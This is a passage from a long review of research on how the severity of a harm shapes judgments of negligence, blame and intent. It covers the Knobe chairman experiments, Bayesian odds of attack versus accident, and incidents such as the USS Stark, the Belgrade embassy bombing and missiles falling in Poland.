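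In this experiment, negligence explained punishment less well than it explained blame. For each extra point of perceived severity, people raised punishment by 0.44 points, and judgments of negligence, causal responsibility and intention together accounted for less than half of that rise. Most people gave a severe punishment only if the homeowner had both been careless and caused a death. Perceived carelessness can explain most of the extra blame, but not why people so rarely punish a careless person who was lucky.

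As in Alicke's studies, mediation analysis doesn't settle whether people judged carelessness or blame first. Giving the homeowner different weapons shows that carelessness affects blame, but not that people saw the unlucky homeowner as more careless before they blamed him. Nobes and colleagues think this order is the simpler explanation, but accept that the influence may go both ways.

Kneer and Machery, and later Kneer and Skoczeń, blame hindsight bias, because people's estimates of the harm's likelihood accounted for the extra negligence they saw. Nobes and colleagues doubt this too, and suggest that readers learned something from the outcome. Most readers, like the homeowner, would at first have assumed that the noise upstairs was a burglar. Learning that it was the boyfriend reminded them that it might have been someone harmless, and that the homeowner could have shouted a warning first.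 On this account, the readers were right to change their minds. Whether that is fair to the homeowner depends on whether he could have thought of the possibility himself. He knew that his family was away, but he did not know that his daughter had lent anyone her keys.

### From "should have known" to "on purpose"

In 2012, an Italian court sentenced a group of scientists and a former government official to six years in prison for manslaughter because they had not warned the public of an earthquake at L'Aquila that killed 300 people. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight* (2016) treats the verdict as a probable case of hindsight bias, and an appeal court cleared the scientists in 2014. The first court thought the defendants should have known of the danger, but it did not suppose that they wanted anyone to die.

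To get from foreseeability to intent, an observer has to conclude that the agent actually knew the harm would happen, and then that the agent acted because of it and not in spite of it. There is little experimental evidence that people draw either conclusion. In the bathtub story, the drowning raised ratings of what the mother should have expected, but not of what she *did* expect. In the company chairman story, where the chairman clearly knew about the harm, far fewer people said that he intended it than that he did it intentionally. Hindsight might therefore raise ratings of acting intentionally, if it first persuaded people that the agent foresaw the harm, but it is much less likely to raise ratings of intent.

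The argument could extend from foreseeability to intent. Someone who thinks a harm was obvious has to explain why the agent did not avoid it, and "she didn't notice" becomes harder to believe the more competent she is. If a pharmacist hands over a fatal dose and the mistake looks glaring afterwards, an observer may decide that no trained pharmacist could have made it by accident. To reach that conclusion, the observer must overestimate how obvious the danger was and firmly believe in the pharmacist's skill. Fischhoff, Baron and Hershey, and Kamin and Rachlinski did not test this, since none of them asked whether anybody had wanted the harm.

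Nobes and colleagues did ask how far the homeowner intended to kill the person inside before he opened the door. In the first experiment, perceived intention accounted for only 0.03 points of the rise in blame. In the second, it accounted for 0.02 points per point of severity, compared with 0.17 for negligence. This is the most direct evidence on whether a bad outcome that makes harm look foreseeable also makes it look intended, and the results suggest that it does not. The test is not a strong one, because almost everyone thought the homeowner had little or no intention to kill, whichever version they read.

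Baron and Hershey argue that outcomes can inform us about what a decision-maker believed, but never about what the decision-maker wanted. That holds in their gambles, where everyone knows what the decision-maker chose and a wheel determines the outcome. It is less convincing for an explosion with an unknown cause, because the observer does not know what anyone chose to do. They also quote the French philosopher Antoine Arnauld, who complained in 1662 that people judge the intention of an act by its outcome. But the person in Arnauld's example acted as wisely as anyone could and was blamed for bad luck, so people mainly misjudged his wisdom rather than his intention.

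The French judges' result is the hardest for the hindsight account to explain. The mayor was warned of the harm in both versions, so hindsight could not have made it look more foreseeable in the severe version, yet the judges who read that version considered the harm much more intentional.

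## The view that moral badness is part of what "intentional" means

The French judges may have correctly understood that in both versions the mayor expects harm and does not care about it. They could still call only the worse harm intentional if the ordinary meaning of the word depends partly on how bad the result is. Their ratings would then reflect what people mean by "intentional", and we would not need hindsight or a wish to blame to explain them.

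### The chairman and the environment

This view grew out of an experiment on foreseen side effects. Philosophers disagreed about whether anyone can bring about a side effect intentionally. Alfred Mele's analysis implied that no one can, while Michael Bratman's implied that people sometimes can. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, put the question to 78 people in a Manhattan park.

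Some participants read a story in which a company's vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, which does harm the environment. The other participants read the same story with "help" in place of "harm". Of those who read about harm, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Of those who read about help, 77% said he did not help it intentionally.

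Knobe then told 42 people about a lieutenant who orders a squad to the top of a hill. In one version, the lieutenant knows that the move will take the men into the enemy's line of fire, and in the other, he knows that it will take them out of it. In both, he cares only about capturing the hill. Again, 77% said that he intentionally put the men in the line of fire, and 70% said that he did not intentionally take them out of it.

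Later studies have found the same asymmetry. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, repeated the chairman experiment with a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. In the harm story 90.5% said that the chairman acted intentionally, and in the help story 92.5% said that he did not. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde gave both stories to 36 French judges, a different group from those who read about the highway. The judges called the harm intentional in 86% of cases and the help in 11%. Most people who read about both mothers in the bathtub story rated them the same, but 78% of these judges answered the two chairman stories differently, so the asymmetry does not seem to be a mistake that people correct once they can compare the stories.

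### A norm inside the concept

Knobe first suspected that blame explained the difference. On a scale from 0 to 6, people gave agents in the harmful stories an average of 4.8 for blame and agents in the helpful stories an average of 1.4 for praise. The more blame or praise people gave, the more likely they were to call the side effect intentional.

Knobe later left blame out of the explanation, in *Person as Scientist, Person as Moralist*. He starts instead from people's judgment of what attitude a person should have towards harming the environment, which they can make before they know anything about the chairman. In his model, people place an agent's attitude on a scale from strongly against to strongly in favour and compare it with a *default*, the attitude they would expect someone to have. The default is mild approval for helping the environment and at least mild disapproval for harming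 it. The chairman is indifferent in both stories, so his attitude is less favourable than the default when the programme helps the environment and more favourable than the default when it causes harm.

Knobe compares this to a teacher who sets a default score of 75% for an easy test and 65% for a hard one, and gives an A to any score at least 20 points above the default. A score of 90% then earns an A on the hard test but not on the easy one.

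The asymmetry extends beyond "intentionally", so he worked the model out for the phrase "in favour". On a scale from 1 to 7, people's agreement that the chairman *decided* to harm the environment averaged 4.6, compared with 2.7 for deciding to help it. Agreement that the chairman was *in favour* of the effect averaged 3.8 for harm and 2.6 for help.

Philosophers call this a competence account, because it treats the answers as skilled use of a concept and not as mistakes in applying it. The argument for it runs as follows:

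1. The chairman has the same state of mind in both stories, since he knows what will happen to the environment and does not care.
2. Most people say that he harmed the environment intentionally but did not help it intentionally.
3. Their answers show how they apply the concept, without distortion from anything else.
4. The only other difference between the stories is that one effect is bad and the other is good.
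5. So the ordinary concept of acting intentionally is sensitive to whether an effect is bad.

The philosopher Richard Holton has a version based on norms, meaning rules about what people ought to do. On his account, a person who knowingly breaks a norm breaks it intentionally, but a person follows a norm intentionally only if guided by it. The chairman who helps the environment is guided only by profit, so he does not follow a norm intentionally. Proft, Dieball and Rakoczy (2019) point out that this should hold for any such norm, moral or not.

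### A broken norm as a clue to the mind

Uttich and Lombrozo (2010), in *Norms inform mental state ascriptions*, agree that norms matter and that people are reasoning well, but they deny that moral badness is part of the concept of intentional action. Nobody concludes that a speaker at a graduation ceremony loves black gowns, because custom explains the gown. Someone who wears one in a café must have some reason of their own. Likewise, a chairman who harms the environment shows that he values profit more than the environment, whereas one who happens to help it does not. Uttich and Lombrozo call the influence of norms "evidential, not constitutive", so the concept itself can stay morally neutral.

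To test this, they kept the act and the harm the same and changed only the norm. The chairman approves a programme with a 25% chance of harming the environment, and the harm occurs. In one version, the industry standard allows such programmes only if the chance is below 5%, so he breaks it. In the other, the limit is 45%, so he keeps to it. The 431 participants rated how appropriate it was to say that the harm was intentional, and the average was 4.96 out of 7 when he broke the standard and 4.42 when he kept to it (*d* ≈ 0.32). In an earlier experiment with 300 students, breaking a convention about the colour of a product had a similar effect, although nothing moral was at stake.

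That gap is small next to the one between harm and help. When Uttich and Lombrozo ran Knobe's original story, ratings averaged 5.3 for harm and 1.4 for help. But most people probably thought that harming the environment broke a norm even if the industry standard allowed it, which would have kept the average above the middle of the scale under either standard.

Another of their experiments, with 96 students, replaced the chairman with an underling of a superhero or a supervillain. Ratings of the superhero's underling showed the usual asymmetry. For the supervillain's underling, whose job is to do evil, the asymmetry disappeared, and students rated helpful side effects slightly more intentional than harmful ones. The students still privately thought the harm was bad, so if moral badness were part of the concept, the harm should have seemed more intentional in both settings. Each version had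 only eight students, but Papadopoulos and Hayes (2018), in *What matters when judging intentionality*, also found that breaking a norm raised ratings for good and bad side effects alike, even after accounting for how bad people thought the side effects were.

Uttich and Lombrozo's account implies that an observer who rates a more severe harm as more intentional has changed her mind about the agent, whereas Knobe's allows that she may believe the same things about the agent and just think the word "intentional" now fits. The evidence conflicts. Uttich and Lombrozo's students predicted worse future behaviour from a chairman who had harmed the environment than from one who had helped it. But a reply to Knobe, *Moral evaluation shapes linguistic reports of others’ psychological states, not theory-of-mind judgments*, reports that moral standards did not affect how people used the idea of desire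 to predict the chairman's choice, even if they affected how people described his desires.

### Do people mean "blameworthy"?

Other critics attack the third premise. Someone asked whether their building has a bathroom may say no if the bathroom has been boarded up for three years, because they can guess what the questioner wants to know. The philosophers Fred Adams and Annie Steadman think that people likewise hear the question about the chairman as asking whether he is to blame, so answering that he did not harm the environment intentionally would sound like an excuse.

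If so, people should stop calling the harm intentional once they can blame the chairman in some other way. Shaun Nichols and Joseph Ulatowski expected this result. They asked people whether the chairman harmed the environment intentionally and is responsible, or did not harm it intentionally but is still responsible. People chose "intentionally" as often as before. People with Asperger's syndrome, who tend to take questions literally, also showed the usual asymmetry.

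A newer version of the objection, from *Understanding Side-Effect Intentionality Asymmetries* (2020), is harder to dismiss. The paper reports four experiments in which people took the question about helping more literally than the question about harming. Mott and Solomon (2026) explain in *Contrasting Guilty Minds* that, on this account, "intentionally" has the same meaning in both questions, but people apply it to different things. For example, a reader asked about harm might be agreeing only that the chairman went ahead on purpose.

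Knobe argues against Alicke's view that the wish to blame comes first. He cites patients with damage to a part of the brain involved in emotion, who react little to things that upset other people but who all called the harm intentional. People also generally judge intent faster than they judge blame. Knobe accepts that neither finding rules out a quick, unemotional disapproval. He also cites unpublished work in which making the chairman nicer or nastier changed blame but not ratings of intentionality. Strohmaier and Kneer, however, found that character did change such ratings.

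### Does the chairman want the harm?

In *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?* (2010), Guglielmo and Malle argue that people see different states of mind in the two stories, because "I don't care" means something different in each. They deny that blame distorts the judgments. Most people would be reluctant to harm the environment, so a chairman who doesn't mind harming it seems closer to wanting the harm than a chairman who doesn't care about helping it seems to wanting the help. If people see more desire in the harm story, the ordinary requirement that an intentional act be wanted could explain the gap in their judgments.

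Perceived attitude clearly matters. In a story by the philosophers Mark Phelan and Hagop Sarkissian, a city planner cleans up pollution knowing that jobs will be lost, and feels awful about it. People thought the job losses were bad but did not call them intentional. This is consistent with Knobe's view, because regret puts the planner closer to the attitude that people expect. Guglielmo and Malle also found that people who could choose among several descriptions thought "knowingly" fitted the chairman best. Other work shows that people still accept "intentionally" for such cases, so they seem to regard acting knowingly as one way of acting intentionally.

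Cova, Lantian and Boudesseul (2016), in *Can the Knobe Effect Be Explained Away?*, tested whether objections like these account for the whole effect. Their first study found that the standard questions do not exaggerate how intentional people think a side effect is, which counts against the idea that people only mean "blameworthy" by "intentional". The other two studies measured non-moral factors, such as the beliefs and desires that people attributed to the agent. Mediation analysis showed that, after accounting for these factors, people's moral evaluations still explained part of the difference in how intentional they judged good and bad side effects to be.

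Cova and colleagues' conclusion that morality plays an "irreducible" role is a little strong. A few rating scales measure perceived desire only roughly, and whatever they miss can show up in the analysis as an effect of moral evaluation, because people who think the chairman is wicked also tend to think he wanted the harm. But nobody has shown that non-moral factors explain the gap completely, and defenders of that view now need to do so.

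### Does everyone have the same concept?

The argument also depends on treating most people's answers as evidence of a single ordinary concept. In Knobe's experiment 18% of readers denied that the harm was intentional, as did 9.5% in Germany. Among the 59 French lawyers Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde studied, 41% did not call the harm intentional. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues found that the size of the effect varied with gender, migration background and whether people had managerial jobs. They conclude that there is almost certainly no single true explanation.

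Perhaps some people require a desire for the result to call it intentional, while others think foresight is enough if the result is bad. Or the same person may use "intentionally" in several senses. Cova argued in an earlier paper with Emmanuel Dupoux and Pierre Jacob that the word can mean the opposite of "carelessly", "unwillingly" or "accidentally", depending on the context. Similarly, Mott and Solomon found that mock jurors were less likely to say that someone caused a harm "knowingly" when the instructions also mentioned "recklessly".

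### Harm that is worse, not just bad

Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde argue that competence accounts have difficulty explaining why people judge bad and worse harms differently. In norm-based accounts, an act either breaks a norm or it does not. Temporarily disturbing animals and killing them both break the norm against harming the environment. The accounts therefore predict equal ratings for mild and severe harm, but the judges in the highway study rated the two differently.

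Oda (2023) found no significant effect of the number of deaths on judgments of intentionality, as a two-valued account predicts. In a Japanese version of the lieutenant story, none, five or all of the squad's ten men die. The median rating of intentionality, on a scale from 0 to 8, was 7 with no deaths and 8 with five or ten. Blame was higher when men died. However, about half of the readers gave the maximum intentionality rating even when everyone survived, so there was little room for an increase. Oda also varied only chance severity, because the lieutenant expects some men to die in all three versions.

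A two-valued concept can still produce averages that rise with severity, because people may disagree about whether a mild harm breaks the norm. Suppose that everyone who thinks it does gives a rating of 6 and everyone else gives a 2. If a third of people think that disturbing the animals breaks the norm, the average is 3.33. If four-fifths think that killing them does, it is 5.2. These are almost exactly the averages in the highway study, although nothing shows that the judges' ratings split this way. On this account, severity should stop mattering once everybody agrees that the harm is serious.

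The other possible repair is to say that causing worse harm breaks a weightier norm. Knobe built his model to compare good with bad, but it can easily include this. Suppose indifference counts as 0 on the scale of attitudes, and people expect an attitude of −1 towards disturbing animals and −4 towards killing them. The mayor's indifference is then one point above what people expect in the mild case and four points above it in the severe case, so his act seems more intentional although his attitude is the same.

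This version has problems. In law, whether a defendant had a guilty mind is a separate question from how much damage was done, and Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde point out that the law could hardly adopt a concept that mixes the two. It would have to state, for each crime, how much harm turns foresight into intent. This version also ties the effect to foreseen severity, since the expected attitude concerns harm the agent knew about. If unforeseeable deaths also raised ratings, the weight of the norm could not explain it. And unless a norm's weight can be measured independently of the ratings, almost any pattern of ratings would fit this version.

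Uttich and Lombrozo's account can include weight more naturally, because they already say that the agent's reason must be strong enough to outweigh the norm. Let *g* be the value of the project to the mayor, *h* the size of the harm and *v* how much he minds each unit of harm. If he goes ahead knowingly, then

*v* × *h* < *g*, so *v* < *g* / *h*

If the project is worth 10 to him, accepting a harm of 2 shows only that *v* is below 5, while accepting a harm of 20 shows that it is below 0.5. Accepting the worse harm is therefore stronger evidence that he cares little, and Uttich and Lombrozo suggest that caring little may be enough for people to call a harm intentional.

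The severity of the harm is not evidence that the mayor wanted the animals to die, because he would have approved the highway in both the mild and the severe version whether he wanted that or did not care. He also tells his adviser that he doesn't care at all about the environment, so someone who believes him learns nothing more about his attitude from the size of the harm. Severity can help to distinguish malice from indifference only where a malicious person would have acted differently, for example by choosing a route that killed more animals.

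## The view that severe harm is evidence of an attack

The mayor's observers knew that he had approved the highway and what his adviser had told him, so they could learn little more about his state of mind from the dead animals. After a real explosion, investigators often don't know whether anybody caused it on purpose. The fourth explanation concerns cases like this. If attacks usually do more damage than accidents, an observer has good reason to become more suspicious as the damage grows, even if she has no wish to blame anyone and doesn't overestimate what anyone could have foreseen.

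### The odds before and after

Suppose every incident is either an attack or an accident, and the observer has some idea of how common attacks are before she learns how much damage there was. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in light of evidence, combines that idea with what she learns about the damage.

Out of all incidents, the share that are attacks with severity *S* is P(attack) × P(*S* | attack), where the second term is the proportion of attacks that do that much damage. The share that are accidents with the same severity is P(accident) × P(*S* | accident). An observer who has seen *S* can ignore every incident with a different severity, so only these two shares matter. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that this incident was an attack:

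P(attack | *S*) / P(accident | *S*) = [P(attack) / P(accident)] × [P(*S* | attack) / P(*S* | accident)]

The first bracket is the odds that the harm was an attack rather than an accident, before anyone knows the damage. The second is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable that damage is if the harm was an attack than if it was an accident.

In this invented example, 5% of incidents are attacks, so the starting odds of an attack are 1 to 19. If 10% of attacks and 1% of accidents cause catastrophes, the likelihood ratio for a catastrophe is 10. The odds of an attack after a catastrophe are then 10 to 19, a probability of about 34%. If 50% of attacks and 90% of accidents cause minor harm, the likelihood ratio for minor harm is 5/9, and the probability of an attack falls to about 3%. The remaining 40% of attacks and 9% of accidents cause moderate harm. The table applies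 these figures to 1,000 incidents.

| Damage | Attacks | Accidents | Likelihood ratio | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 25 | 855 | 0.56 | 3% |
| Moderate | 20 | 85.5 | 4.4 | 19% |
| Catastrophic | 5 | 9.5 | 10 | 34% |
| All incidents | 50 | 950 | | 5% |

If we weight the three probabilities by how often each kind of damage occurs, they average exactly 5%, the probability of an attack before the damage is known. The weighted average equals this initial probability whatever figures we start with. An observer who becomes more suspicious after a catastrophe therefore has to become less suspicious after a minor incident. Someone whose suspicion rises after bad news but never falls after good news is not following the rule, even if each rise looks reasonable by itself.

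The starting odds matter as much as the damage. A likelihood ratio of 10 in favor of an attack raises a 1% probability to only 9%, but a 20% probability to 71%. Two people who agree about how much damage attacks and accidents do can therefore disagree about whether a particular catastrophe was an attack. An AI agent that had learned the wrong base rate of attacks in training would likewise misjudge the probability of an attack.

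### When severity carries no information

Intent affects the damage only through what the agent does. An attacker may choose a crowded hour, a larger charge or a weak point in a building. Once an observer knows the hour, the charge and the place, the damage is a further clue only if attackers still do more harm than careless people in exactly those circumstances. If *K* stands for everything the observer knows about the act, severity carries no information when

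P(*S* | attack, *K*) = P(*S* | accident, *K*)

The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the odds should stay where they were.

Suppose a man dropped a lit cigarette behind a warehouse at three in the morning, the wind changed without warning, and the whole street burned. An investigator wants to know whether he dropped it on purpose. The wind made the fire far worse, but it was equally likely to change whether he was careless or an arsonist, so the extent of the damage is not evidence of intent. If forecasters had predicted the wind, the damage would be evidence of intent, because an arsonist might have waited for such a night.

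The same reasoning applies to Cynthia and the leaves. Someone who heard only that a car had hit two children in a leaf pile could reasonably wonder whether the driver knew they were there, because a murderer would choose a pile with children in it and an ordinary driver would hit such a pile only by terrible luck. Readers of the story know why she drove into the leaves and that she did not expect to hit anyone, so the deaths should not make them more suspicious.

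An observer who knows little about an act can therefore reasonably treat severe harm as evidence that the harm was intended. This inference is not justified when a story supplies all the relevant facts and chance determines how severe the harm is. If readers of such a story still give higher ratings of intent when the harm is more severe, they are either making a mistake or filling in details that the story left out.

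Severe damage can also be evidence against an attack. An attacker who fears reprisal has a reason to keep the damage small enough for the victim to let it pass. Suppose that catastrophe follows only 0.2% of attacks by such cautious people, against 1% of accidents. The likelihood ratio is then 0.2, so the odds of an attack fall from 1 to 19 to 1 to 95, and its probability drops from 5% to about 1%. Minor damage is only slightly stronger evidence of an attack, because most accidents are minor too. If 95% of the cautious attacks do minor damage, against 90% of accidents, a minor incident raises the probability only from 5% to 5.3%.

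Whether severe harm counts for or against an attack depends on what the observer thinks attackers want. A terrorist group that seeks publicity will leave a very different amount of damage from a government that wants to be able to deny involvement. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes the general point about a different clue in his post *Oswald evidence* (2013). Lee Harvey Oswald had his job in the building on President Kennedy's route before anyone chose the route, and a correspondent asked whether this bore on the conspiracy theory. Gelman replied that it should shift the probability of a conspiracy a bit, but that the size and even the direction of the shift depended on the model one assumed.

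### How sound inference misreads the worst accidents

An observer can follow the rule perfectly and still treat most catastrophes wrongly. In the table, 14.5 of the 1,000 incidents are catastrophic, and 9.5 of those are accidents. Her estimate that a catastrophe has a 34% chance of being an attack is correct, but if she responds to every catastrophe as an attack, she will treat the 9.5 accidents wrongly.

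Let *p* be the probability of an attack, *m* the cost of leaving an attack unanswered and *c* the cost of retaliating over an accident. Retaliation has the lower expected cost when

*p* × *m* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, which means *p* > *c* / (*c* + *m*)

A government that thinks ignoring an attack is a little more than twice as bad as punishing an accident will retaliate whenever the probability of an attack is above 30%. With the figures in the table, it retaliates after every catastrophe and nothing else. It is right 5 times and wrong 9.5 times. All the accidents it punishes are among the worst, since it punishes none of the 940.5 lesser ones. It also ignores 45 of the 50 attacks.

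The government needs evidence other than the severity of the damage, because the 5 attacks and the 9.5 accidents were equally catastrophic. Suppose that investigators find a worn valve in the wreckage, and that among catastrophes a worn valve turns up five times as often after accidents as after attacks. The likelihood ratio is then 0.2, which reduces the odds of an attack from 10 in 19 to 2 in 19 and the probability to under 10%. The government would then hold back. But finding the valve takes time, and a government that responds within hours will act almost entirely on the severity of the damage.

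Attackers may also learn that only catastrophes bring retaliation, and those who can control the damage will keep it below that level. Suppose this reduces the share of attacks that end in catastrophe from 10% to 1%. Accidents and attacks are then equally likely to end in catastrophe, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability that a catastrophe was an attack falls back to 5%. A government that kept using the old figures and retaliated after every catastrophe would be punishing accidents 19 times out of 20.

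### Matching big effects to big causes

People seem to infer the cause of an event from the size of its effects, though not always soundly. They attribute a president's murder to a conspiracy more often than they do a failed attempt. The psychologists Clark McCauley and Susan Jacques suggested in 1979 that this could be good reasoning, because a group of plotters seems more likely to succeed than a lone gunman. If plotters succeeded half the time and lone gunmen a fifth of the time, a death would be evidence of a plot, with a likelihood ratio of 2.5.

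LeBoeuf and Norton's *Consequence-Cause Matching* (2010), a draft of an article that appeared in 2012, removed this justification by keeping the event the same and having someone unconnected with its cause decide how bad the consequences were. In one experiment, a student named Adam loses an essay when his computer crashes the day before the deadline. His professor either gives him more time or refuses, in which case Adam loses his degree and a job. Participants then chose whether the crash was more likely caused by a virus from a hacker who wanted to wipe people's files everywhere or by a cooling fan that the manufacturer had installed badly. The table shows how many chose the larger cause in this experiment and two others.

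| Event | Who determined the final harm | Larger and smaller cause | Chose larger cause after great harm | Chose larger cause after little harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer crash (129 students) | The professor | Virus or faulty fan | 73% | 56% |
| Murder of a president (74 students) | Another country's prime minister, who provoked or avoided a war | Conspiracy or lone gunman | 76% | 54% |
| Disease in a zoo (130 students) | The keepers, who controlled it late or early | Bear or rabbit | 36% | 20% |

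A study of 224 people found something similar for a real murder, Kennedy's assassination. Among those who read that it had prolonged the Vietnam War and led to 40,000 more American deaths, 75% favoured a conspiracy theory, compared with 64% of those who read that it had made no difference to the war.

A professor's willingness to grant an extension doesn't depend on whether a virus or a fan broke the computer, so the correct likelihood ratio is 1 and the two groups should have answered the same way. The zoo is a weaker case because a disease that kills nearly every animal before the keepers can control it may be a worse disease, and readers may have had some reason to connect a worse disease with the bear.

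The computer crash comes closest to a judgment of intent, because one cause was a malicious act, a virus, and the other was careless work. The greater loss moved answers 17 percentage points towards the virus. But the virus was also the bigger problem, and people may have chosen it for its size. The same pattern appeared with the bear and the rabbit, neither of which intended anything. A bad outcome can also lead people to choose a bad cause when size isn't a factor. In another experiment, 40 students were told about a man named Steve who quarrelled with his wife, then stopped to buy her flowers, and got to work 25 minutes late. When he lost his job over it, 75% named the quarrel as the main cause of the delay. When a postponed meeting led to the promise of a promotion, 40% did.

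If people match effects to causes by size, a disaster should sometimes look less like an attack to them. For example, they should blame an air disaster on a design flaw in a whole fleet of aircraft rather than on one resentful employee with a spanner. LeBoeuf and Norton did not test a case like this.

LeBoeuf and Norton argue that people match causes to consequences partly because they want the world to be predictable. To test this, they asked 139 students to write about a time when life had been either predictable or unpredictable, then gave them Adam's story. Among those who had written about unpredictability, 44% chose the virus after the large loss and 20% after the small one. Among those who had written about predictability, the figures were 43% and 41%. An inference from evidence should not depend on what someone has just been writing about, so this result counts against the charitable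 view that matching is an ordinary use of Bayes' theorem. In the abstract of the published article, they say more cautiously that matching "may arise" from this motive.

The statistics are also a reason for some caution. In the five comparisons between good and bad or large and small outcomes, the p-values (the chance of a gap at least that wide if the outcome made no difference) all lie between 0.03 and 0.055. A solid effect would normally produce some much smaller p-values. The baseline also varied a lot. After the small loss, 56% chose the virus in the first experiment, but only 20% of the students who had been thinking about unpredictability did. The direction of the effect is probably right, but its size is uncertain.

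A belief about the cause can also change what people choose to do. In the last experiment, 148 students read the version in which Adam loses his job. Some had just watched a clip from *The Simpsons* in which tiny changes to the past have enormous consequences, and the others had watched an unrelated clip. The *Simpsons* clip gave no new information about computers. Among those who saw it, 44% blamed the virus, against 59% of the others. When asked whether a university should spend a $1 million grant on virus protection or scholarships, 22% chose virus protection, against 40% of the others. Only the second difference was statistically significant.

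Observers may also misjudge the probabilities that the rule requires. In German-language experiments on side effects, people judged a harmful side effect more probable than a beneficial one, even where the objective odds suggested otherwise. These experiments compared harm with benefit, so they are only indirect evidence about how people judge more and less severe harms. If the error grows with severity, it should make an attack seem less likely. Someone who thinks that catastrophe follows 2% of accidents instead of 1% will use a likelihood ratio of 5 instead of 10, and will put the probability of an attack at 21% instead of 34%.

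Hindsight bias could have the same result. Suppose that knowing about the catastrophe adds ten percentage points to its apparent probability under either cause, so that it seems to follow 20% of attacks and 11% of accidents. The likelihood ratio then falls to 1.8, and the probability of an attack falls to about 9%. An observer who thinks the disaster was bound to happen sooner or later has less reason to explain it by an attack. So hindsight may make observers less likely to suspect an attack, even though it makes a known agent look careless.

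### Incidents between states

Governments have to make these judgments quickly and with poor information. On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the USS Stark, an American frigate in the Persian Gulf, and killed 37 sailors. Iraq expressed regret and said the pilot had mistaken the ship for an Iranian one. The United States accepted that the attack was a mistake, although Iraq did not let American investigators question the pilot. President Reagan put much of the blame on Iran for continuing the war, and a Navy inquiry faulted the Stark's officers for failing to defend her.

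On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. President Clinton apologised. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told Congress that the agency had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms-procurement office but had the wrong location for it. The Chinese government rejected the American explanation as unconvincing, and many people in China still believe that the bombing was deliberate.

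The third incident happened on 15 November 2022, while Russia was firing missiles at Ukraine. A missile killed two workers at a grain-drying facility in Przewodów, a Polish village about six kilometres from the Ukrainian border (The Moscow Times, *Poland says missile that killed 2 in 2022 was Ukrainian*, 2023). Poland belongs to NATO, whose members have promised to defend one another, so many people feared a wider war. Poland and NATO then concluded that the missile was probably Ukrainian and had been fired to intercept the Russian barrage. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Polish government confirms Ukrainian air defense missile fell on Polish soil*, investigators reportedly found that Ukraine had launched two S-300 missiles. One hit its target, while the other strayed into Poland and did not self-destruct.

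Ukraine denied that the missile was its own. In October 2026, Rzeczpospolita's *Śledztwo w sprawie rakiety, która zabiła dwóch Polaków* (2026) reported that Ukrainian prosecutors had not yet answered Polish requests for help and that the Polish inquiry remained suspended. Polish prosecutors thought that the missile was most probably Ukrainian and that its fall could have been an accident. The news agency Interfax-Ukraine reported that officials still blamed Russia because it had launched the barrage.

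The starting odds explain these verdicts better than severity does. The United States accepted that the 1987 incident was an accident, although it had by far the most deaths and the Americans knew that the Iraqi pilot had fired on purpose. China suspected malice over three deaths in 1999. In 1987 the United States was leaning towards Iraq in its war with Iran, and Iraq had strong reasons not to make an enemy of it. In 1999 China opposed the NATO campaign and already distrusted American motives. If an American official began with a 1% chance that Iraq would attack on purpose, and a Chinese official with a 20% chance that the United States would, evidence with the same likelihood ratio of 10 would leave them at 9% and 71%. Both would be reasoning correctly from their starting beliefs.

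In Belgrade, the target was also more suspicious than the death toll. The bombs were accurate and the embassy was a well-known building, so Chinese officials could reasonably doubt that a rich country's intelligence service had got its location wrong. They would probably have been just as suspicious if the bombs had killed nobody. Tenet also testified that this was the only target in the campaign that the CIA had nominated. Sceptics may see that as a sign of intent, while people who accept the American account may attribute the mistake to the agency's inexperience in choosing targets.

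Poland's government had a different suspect in each of two incidents. The news site Rappler reports that worries about escalation eased in 2022 once Poland and NATO believed that the missile was a stray Ukrainian one. The harm was the same, since two workers had died, but Ukraine had no motive for killing them because Poland was helping it. On 20 November 2026, three Russian cruise missiles came down in southeastern Poland, and Notes from Poland's *Poland confirms three objects that struck its territory were all Russian missiles* (2026) reports no injuries or damage to infrastructure. Poland's prime minister nevertheless called the strikes "an intentional provocation", according to The Irish Times' *Nato jets scrambled after Russian missiles and drone hit Poland* (2026).

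President Trump disagreed with the Polish prime minister. In Meduza's *Trump says Putin launched a couple of small missiles into Poland* (2026), he describes them as "little missiles" that had landed "by mistake". The Russian government denied that the missiles were Russian, as Notes from Poland's *Russia denies its missiles hit Poland* (2026) reports, although Polish prosecutors had traced them to a factory near Moscow. Trump and the prime minister were judging the same harmless strikes, so the amount of damage cannot explain their disagreement.

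The strikes may be another case of an attacker keeping the damage small. NV's *Kremlin seeks to normalize attacks* (2026) reports that the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, believes Russia launched the missiles deliberately to deter support for Ukraine and test NATO's response. They fell on a day when countries supporting Ukraine were holding military drills in Poland, about 35 kilometres away. The institute warned that NATO risked raising the threshold at which it responds. If the institute is right, the lack of casualties does not suggest an accident, because such a test works best when it gives NATO little reason to retaliate.

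Official verdicts are also imperfect evidence of what officials believe. A government that wants to avoid a war has a reason to accept an apology it half doubts, and one that wants more help from its allies has a reason to stress the threat. To isolate the effect of severity, we would need two incidents between the same governments, at about the same time and with the same evidence about the cause, in which luck alone made one deadlier. The two Polish incidents had the same victim and were part of the same war, but different countries fired the missiles, and the second incident came after four more years of fighting.

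## Does worse harm raise ratings of intent, or only of blame?

Since the 1960s, experimenters have written stories that differ only in the severity of the harm, which real incidents between governments never do. Most of these researchers have asked participants about responsibility, blame or punishment. Fewer have tested whether people see a worse harm as more intentional, and their results conflict.

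### Responsibility and blame

In Walster's 1966 experiment, people held the owner of a runaway car more responsible when it injured someone than when it hit a tree stump. Walster thought that fear explained this. People can accept that a small accident happened by chance, but it frightens them to think that a terrible one could happen to anybody. If they blame the owner, they can tell themselves that they would have checked the handbrake.

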